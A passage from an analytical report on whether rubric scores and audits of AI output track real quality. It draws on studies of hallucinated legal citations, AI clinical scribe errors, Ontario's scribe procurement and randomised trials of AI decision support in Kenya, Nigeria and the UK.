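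LLRX notes that the study did not cover two newer products, Lexis' Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026. Errors from newer tools can therefore still reach a court, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often they do.

Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time, to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up more than 8,000 citations in two legal databases. Around 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models referred to a non-existent case or gave a case name that did not match the reference. That share fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These figures leave out citations to real cases that do not support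 the claim, so the full error rates were probably higher.

Rates per citation can also understate the risk to a client. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being false, a document with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23%, the chance would be 12%. Real errors probably cluster in some documents, so both chances would be lower. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cited more cases per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

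### Court cases without a denominator

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Each entry lists who used the AI, which tool they used, what was invented and how the court responded. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

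These errors occurred in real filings, and a judge or an opposing party usually found them. But the counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. If courts had found 2,000 bad filings, the rate of detected errors would be 1% if people had drafted 200,000 filings with AI, but 0.1% if they had drafted two million. A rising count could mean that AI makes more mistakes, that more people use it or that courts check more carefully.

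The databases also miss cases, including any errors that nobody notices. Judges had questioned one lawyer about invented citations in his briefs, but Stanford CIS, a research center that analysed Charlotin's US data, left him out because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. The center warns that the sample is not comprehensive.

A fair comparison would also need the error rate of lawyers working without AI. Liu and colleagues ran their citation checker on briefs from before language models were widespread and found several errors in filings to state supreme courts.

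### Audits of clinical notes

Audits in medicine are more informative, partly because auditors can check the work against a recording of the consultation. Most concern AI scribes, which draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A clinician is supposed to check and sign the draft.

The audit closest to everyday practice took place at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed material in 9.3%.

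The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, had an error rated 4 or 5. Examples include a wrong instruction to keep taking the same dose of the diabetes drug metformin and a missing discussion of a CT scan. If the 356 notes were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 3.4% to 8.2%, or roughly 260 to 620 of all 7,545 notes.

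The notes were not a random sample. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested. They typically worked from memory about four hours after the visit, and a physician who overlooked something during the visit might not notice that it was missing from the note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, another medical group also had clinicians audit their own notes but chose the notes at random.

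The Davis team audited drafts, so its figures do not show how many errors remained in patients' records. Separate data on 960 notes give some idea of how much physicians corrected. They left 14.9% of these drafts unchanged, and the median share of words changed was 9%.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used stronger checks on less realistic material in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two clinicians checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

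| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so common that they accounted for more than three quarters of the major errors. The omission rate was only 3.45%, but that meant an average of nearly four omissions per note.

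These are averages across 18 experiments, some of which used prompts that made the notes worse, so the averages do not describe any product in use. In one set of 25 notes, the clinicians found 4 major hallucinations. In another set, for which the model had first extracted a list of facts, they found 25.

Researchers also audited AI-written discharge summaries for a random sample of 100 emergency visits, drawn from about 202,000 eligible visits. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from clinicians' notes for the study, not for use in patients' care. Two emergency physicians independently checked the summaries and found hallucinations and omissions, though on average the individual errors had a low potential for harm.

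Only one of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries analysed risks to patients, according to a review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist. Hallucination rates in those studies ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, which is not comparable with a per-note rate.

### How the auditor's standard changes the count

In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited clinical notes and measured how much their method affected the result. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched each note twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one by comparing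 the note with the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements.

The process confirmed 618 findings, which amount to about 265 separate errors because different searches often found the same one. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Of the findings graded for severity, 77% were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. That share is high partly because the process had already discarded less important errors.

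Two scribe products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In another case, a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld a useful drug. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in normal use might have supplied details such as names and visit dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had an error.

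To test the effect of their standard, Fox and colleagues had the stricter of the two models review a fifth of the notes again under a new instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
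|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, original instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, original instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus tiebreaker, original instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, new instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same in every row, so a scribe company could report errors in about a quarter of its notes, or in nearly all of them, without changing its product. Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of these figures is the true rate.

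In checks by human clinicians, one upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors. This suggests that the original standard for confirming findings was too strict, though clinicians may instead tend to accept whatever someone flags for them. Fox and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Flagging some statements that are known to be correct would help, because a careful auditor should reject those flags.

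Expert auditors can also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. The law firm would therefore need to set its standard with worked examples before the audit and apply it in the same way to high-scoring and low-scoring memos. A stricter standard would change both error rates, but the comparison between them would still be fair.

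The same applies to comparisons between AI and people. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. Without the physician figure, a reader might blame AI for all the errors in the AI-written notes. The vendor was evaluating its own product, and the high figure for physicians may partly reflect a strict definition of hallucination.

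Some apparent conflicts also arise because audits count different things. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier scribe audits, but only 23% of the findings in *One note in three*. Yet Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

### How Ontario scored AI scribes

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes is a rare case in which the same systems were both scored and checked for errors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, scored companies on weighted criteria, much like a rubric. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) lists the weights.

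| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, including training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
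| All criteria, including others not shown | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A company needed 371 points for approval and no criterion had a minimum score, so a scribe that scored zero for accuracy could still qualify on the other 510 points. A full score for accuracy was worth about an eighth as many points as a full score for presence in Ontario.

Supply Ontario tested accuracy by giving every company the same two simulated recordings and having medical professionals compare the resulting notes with the recordings. All 20 approved systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine made something up, such as a referral or a finding that there were no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

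These figures count systems rather than notes, so 45% is not the share of notes that contained a hallucination. If every note had the same independent chance of containing one, nine systems out of 20 would imply a rate of about 26% per note. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two recordings. The companies also produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. On the other hand, newer tools may make fewer errors, as the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly.

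Ontario's scores show that a system can pass a weighted assessment while making errors that matter to patients. They do not show whether higher-scoring companies had more accurate scribes, because the Auditor General gives only averages and totals for the approved companies. That comparison would require each company's score and errors, including those of the companies Supply Ontario rejected.

### NOHARM and errors of omission

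The most detailed measure of severe errors comes from test cases rather than deployed work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The researchers disguised the patients' details and made ten variants of each case. Systems had to recommend what the doctor should do.

For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that leaving out the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three rated the harm as severe. The 20 language models and four AI tools for clinicians made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

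More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are easy to count with a list of necessary actions, but a doctor reading a fluent answer without one might not notice that it never mentions an urgent test. The model grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa 0.80 and 0.78), but it often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of harm in real care.

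NOHARM can't validate a rubric either, because the severe errors and the overall score come from the same list of actions.

In a trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with AI assistance often left out good recommendations the AI had made. Auditing the AI's answers therefore can't replace auditing the physician's final plan.

### The missing comparison

The table sets out which audits also had a score for the same work.

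| Audit | Work checked | Who checked it | Error rate | Severity | Score for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers to over 200 test questions per tool | Researchers | 17% to 33% of answers | Not separated in headline rates | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Over 8,000 citations in test documents | Researchers, using legal databases | 1.23% to about 25% of citations | Not graded | None reported |
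| Charlotin | Court filings | Courts and opposing parties | Unknown | Sanctions only | None |
| Taylor | 356 draft notes from real visits | The physicians who used them | Omissions in 18% of notes | 5.3% had a potentially serious error | Calculated from the same error ratings |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from mock consultations | Two clinicians and a senior arbiter | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated | 44% of hallucinations major | None reported |
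| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from replayed consultations | Language models, with samples checked by two clinicians | 31.3% of notes | 77% of graded findings critical | None reported |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Two notes from each of 20 scribes | Medical professionals | All 20 systems made errors | Not graded | Purchasing score, published as averages |
| Wu and colleagues | Recommendations for test cases | Model grader, using physicians' ratings | See severity | Severe in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases | Based on the same rubric |

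The Davis score shows that a total calculated from errors can be high even when a note contains a serious one. Each note started with four points, one for each kind of error, and lost 0.2 points per level of severity. A note with a single error of the highest severity therefore scored 3 out of 4, or 75%. Nineteen notes had a potentially serious error, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight notes with such an error scored 75% or more. The median score was 4 out of 4.

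Other studies come closer by giving the same notes both an overall rating and some check of accuracy. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters used a standard form to compare 18 AI-written notes with clinicians' notes for the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40), mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The raters did not count errors, and with only 18 pairs, such a small difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

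*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six products as good or excellent, but every product left something out. The comparison therefore can't show whether the products with excellent notes left out less than those with good notes.

The law firm could make the missing comparison using the 600 memos it has already scored and audited. After comparing error rates for high and low scores, it should examine the nine high-scoring memos with serious errors to find out why the scoring missed those errors. If five gave a wrong notice date that the grader marked as correct, the firm needs a better grader, or one that can see the lease. If the other four relied on overruled decisions, the rubric also needs a criterion that checks for them.

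## Do better-rated clinical decisions lead to better patient outcomes?

Nobody has yet shown that patients' health improves when AI raises experts' ratings of clinical decisions. In Kenya, doctors gave higher ratings to diagnoses and treatment plans when clinicians had AI assistance, but a randomised trial found no clear difference in how patients fared. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong.

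Most of the scores in these studies are experts' ratings rather than rubric scores. But both measure the process of care, so using either to predict patient outcomes relies on the same link between process and outcome, which Donabedian wanted tested.

### Process measures before AI

Health researchers studied whether better-rated care leads to better outcomes long before language models existed. In 2006, Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow compared more than 3,600 US hospitals on published process measures, such as how often they gave aspirin to heart attack patients. Hospitals at the 75th percentile on the heart attack measures had a one-year death rate about 1.2 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th percentile. For heart failure and pneumonia, the differences were half a percentage point or less.

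The measures therefore predicted deaths, but only weakly. Higher-scoring hospitals may also differ in staffing or in the patients they treat, so even these small differences in deaths may not result from the measured care.

The quality of a clinical note may be an even weaker guide to the quality of care. In 2014 Samuel Edwards and colleagues graded notes for US primary care patients with diabetes or heart disease, and found at most a weak relationship between the grades and measures of the care those patients received. A doctor who treats a patient well may still write a poor note, and a copied template can make the note from a careless visit look thorough.

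### Fewer errors in 40,000 visits

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green signal for no concerns, a yellow one for advice, and a red one for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but need not follow.

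From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between the two groups. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI.

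The table covers the main period, which began in March after a month of familiarisation. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, and the approximate error rates are calculated from those figures.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
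| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

When two physicians rated the same record, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). But random disagreement tends to make differences between groups look smaller, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered, and Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

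The reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and some errors may take months to cause harm. A large reduction in errors may therefore barely change what patients report a week later.

Patient retention can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received drugs that reviewers judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who expected medicine were satisfied when they got it.

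### When a model both advises and grades

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records. The AI group had 21.5% fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's ratings and 12.7% fewer by the physicians' ratings. For history-taking errors, the reductions were 46.5% and 31.8%, respectively.

They suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because a language model had also assessed the clinicians' work during the visits. Penda tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert still showing, told clinicians how they ranked and coached them to improve. Clinicians therefore had a reason to write records that avoided red alerts from GPT-4o, and another model from the same company may have rated those records highly for similar reasons.

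GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another about whether a record contained a history-taking error (kappa 0.28 against 0.26). But it still gave a much larger estimate of the tool's benefit than they did, a difference that agreement figures would not have revealed.

The alerts gave some indication of quality. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green signal. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%, but for tests ordered, the error rate was about 30% regardless of colour. The alerts are the closest thing in the study to an automatic score, but this comparison tests them only against expert ratings.

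OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

### The randomised trial

A mostly different team then tested AI Consult in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main analysis covers 9,347 of them.

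The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to a hospital or emergency care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing the patients' groups. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event from a summary that did not identify the patient's group.

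The same panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, states in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the physicians did not know while rating which clinicians had AI assistance. The paper itself doesn't state whether they knew. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have recognised its wording.

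| Result | Adjusted odds ratio, AI against no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Higher rating for completeness of the note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Higher rating for treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

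An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of the diagnoses made without AI had received a good rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% did with AI. For treatment failure, a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Treatment failure is only partly a patient outcome. A missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription could count as a failure, and deciding whether one occurred requires the same kind of expert judgment as rating a record. AI assistance could therefore lower the failure rate by improving what physicians think of as good care, even if patients got no healthier.

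### Why the raw and adjusted figures point different ways

Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours working without AI, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77, which favours AI.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the patients in the two groups came from very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. For Pipeline, the figures were 2% and 13%. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients. It apparently didn't balance the groups within each clinic, although Penda had done so in the earlier study.

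Clinics differ in how ill their patients are and how readily those patients return. Suppose AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at two clinics, but most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failure is more common:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

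AI can do better within clinics but worse overall, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis allowed for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it comes closer to comparing patients within the same clinic. The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, because they favoured AI at 14 of the 16, although each was very imprecise.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinics and clinicians in the same way in all their main comparisons, rather than trying different adjustments until one favoured AI. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience changed the ratio only to 0.72, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.03. But adjustment relies on a statistical model, and with fewer than 200 failures spread across 103 clinicians, a few unusual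 clinicians could still affect the result.

### Could the trial have detected the expected benefit?

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The ratings in the earlier study gave little reason to expect that large an effect, since AI assistance reduced treatment errors by 13%. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and each error was equally likely to cause one, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or roughly 3 fewer per 1,000 patients. The fall would be smaller if some failures had other causes, unless the tool was especially good at preventing the errors most likely to cause failure.

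The trial's estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. That interval includes both a reduction of 3 and no change, so the result is consistent with the view that the ratings predict outcomes and with the view that they don't.

The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely. If higher ratings reliably meant half as many treatment failures, the trial should probably have shown it. But it was much too small to compare rare harms, as only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalised or died.

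According to NPR's report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives an estimate, of more than 100,000 patients, only for rare events such as hospitalisation and death.

Clinicians also did not act on some of the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. An AI system's advice could therefore score highly and still change patients' care very little.

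### Two groups of doctors in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who only read records reach the same conclusions as physicians who have examined the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then received feedback from a language model and revised the plans if they wished. The model was a 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

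A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's original and revised plans, which were unlabeled and in random order. Because the health workers' plans never affected treatment, the study could show whether a physician who knew the patient thought the AI had improved the plan, but not how either plan would have affected the patient's health.

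The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians at the clinics, however, found an error in about 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often (36% against 38%) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

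Academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two reviewers per patient. They used the treating physician's notes and all the test results, and did not know which plan was which. The table compares the two groups' judgments of the plans for these patients.

| Judgment | Academic physicians: original → revised | Physicians at the clinic: original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 63% → 48% | 93% → 90% |
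| Plan could cause short-term harm | 50% → 38% | 91% → 86% |
| Plan could cause long-term harm | 20% → 12% | 47% → 41% |
| This plan is the less harmful of the two | 13% → 38% | 41% → 34% |

All four of the academic physicians' changes were statistically significant, and none of the clinic physicians' were. But both groups found a fall of roughly 7 or 8 percentage points in plans that could cause long-term harm. The academic estimate was more precise partly because two academics rated each patient. The groups disagreed most clearly in the last row, where academics who had a preference usually chose the revised plan, while the clinic physicians slightly preferred the original.

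As a third measure, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had planned to order them. They could then use the results, rather than a doctor's opinion of the plan, to check which patients needed treatment.

| Condition | Patients with an unnecessary test: original → revised plan | Patients with a missed condition: original → revised plan |
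|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% → 48.3% | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% → 10.7% | 3.7% → 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% → 13.4% | 10.0% → 9.8% |

A test counts as unnecessary here if it came back negative or the patient had no relevant symptoms. AI feedback removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for the other conditions, and barely changed the number of patients whose condition the plan would have missed. The share of cases where the plan gave the wrong treatment for one of these conditions fell from 7.4% to 7.0%, which could be chance. Negative tests can still be worthwhile, because doctors have to test some healthy people to find the ill ones. The study also took place in the dry season, when few people had malaria.

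### Better notes or better care?

AI may improve clinicians' notes more than their care, which would explain all these results. A reviewer can judge only what the clinician wrote down. If a clinician finds an ear infection in a child but doesn't record it, the antibiotic looks unjustified. If AI prompts the clinician to add a sentence about the ear, the treatment plan gets a higher rating, although the child receives the same drug.

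Some of the Kenyan evidence fits this. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. In the randomised trial, physicians rated treatment plans higher overall, but checks of particular decisions found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, for example, the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (interval 0.48 to 1.55). Clinicians using AI also diagnosed no more new cases of high blood pressure than those without it.

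But these checks covered small groups of patients or a few conditions, so they could have missed real improvements. Clinicians also appear to have changed what they prescribed. In the 2025 study, reviewers found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group. In the trial, antibiotic spending was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. Better notes probably account for part of the higher ratings, but neither study can show how much.

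Another possible explanation is that the patient record was incomplete. A physician who has met the patient may know that a plan won't work for reasons that aren't in the record. In Nigeria, the two groups seem to have disagreed most about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic physicians expected large benefits. The clinic physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the drugs. Or the academics, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term risks.

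To test whether better information would have improved the AI's feedback, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated the feedback again. Recommendations about tests moved closer to the physician's plan, but recommendations about drugs hardly changed. The AI still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. If the physician's plan was the better one, missing information explains only part of the problem.

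The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow the AI's good advice than its bad advice. The AI recommended 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and among those, the share was 58%. Another language model, GPT-5, classified the recommendations, so these percentages may contain errors.

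The choice of patients is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two groups of doctors. The researchers picked the 59 patients because the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so these patients don't represent everyone at the clinics. But some of the bad ratings will have been too harsh by chance, so selecting on them would tend to exaggerate the improvement that the clinic physicians saw in the revised plans. They still saw less improvement than the academics did.

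Hostility to AI doesn't explain the difference either. The clinic physicians were slightly better than chance at guessing which plan had been revised, but they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they believed AI had helped. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

### When patients use the AI themselves

How useful an AI system's advice is to the public depends on what people tell the system and what they do with its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios. They had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally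 use.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation between the model and a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
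| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Participants often didn't tell the model about all the symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often left out of their final answer a relevant condition that the model had named. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

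The comparison between models and people is a little unfair, because participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. But the participants without an assigned model faced the same task, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models. Every group of participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone.

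The participants were healthy people reading about imaginary illnesses, so the study measured decisions rather than outcomes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The study's more lasting result is that models can score well on the tests developers use in place of real users even when the people using those models do poorly. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, covering the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

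Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They also did well on different scenarios than real people did. A developer who scored these simulated conversations would have overestimated how much the models helped and learned little about where they failed.

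### Benchmarks and real patients

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that developers should validate medical benchmarks the way psychologists validate questionnaires. They used real clinical data to examine popular benchmarks built from licensing exam questions and found significant gaps in their validity. These were small demonstrations, and exam questions have one right answer, so the findings don't carry over directly to rubrics.

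*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores helped patients. On this view, benchmarks can help people choose which systems to try, but only a study that follows a system's use from the start can justify relying on it.

No published study appears to have tested whether rubric scores for AI advice predict patients' later outcomes. The Kenyan trial may soon make such a study possible. Within a year of publication, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the AI's guidance, the alert colours and the patients' outcomes, along with physicians' ratings of 2,000 visits. About 2% of patients failed treatment, so the rated visits would include only about 40 failures. A researcher could instead use a rubric to score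 all the available AI guidance. If the tool also generated hidden guidance for clinicians without access, as it did in the earlier study, the researcher could compare the scores with nearly 200 failures across both groups. Otherwise, only the 102 failures in the AI group would be usable.

Even then, a link between low scores and treatment failure would not prove that poor advice caused the failure. Complicated patients are harder to advise and more likely to get worse. The researcher would have to compare patients who were equally ill when they arrived.

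## Can scores be tested against legal results and professional careers?

Researchers can test scores against legal results, but a win is weak evidence that any one piece of work was good, because the facts, the law and the judge also affect the outcome. Randomly assigning lawyers to clients removes much of this problem. Licensing exams offer a longer record of scored work and later practice, and their scores predict some results better than others.

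### What a win can show

Suppose the café owner's landlord disputes her notice and sues for the remaining rent. Her lease clearly lets her leave, so the AI system's memo on her case is short and definite, and it scores 95%. Another client's lease has a muddled clause about ending it early, so the memo for that client has to set out three possible readings, and it scores 70%. If the café owner wins and the other client loses, the difference between their leases could explain both the results and the scores that seemed to predict them.

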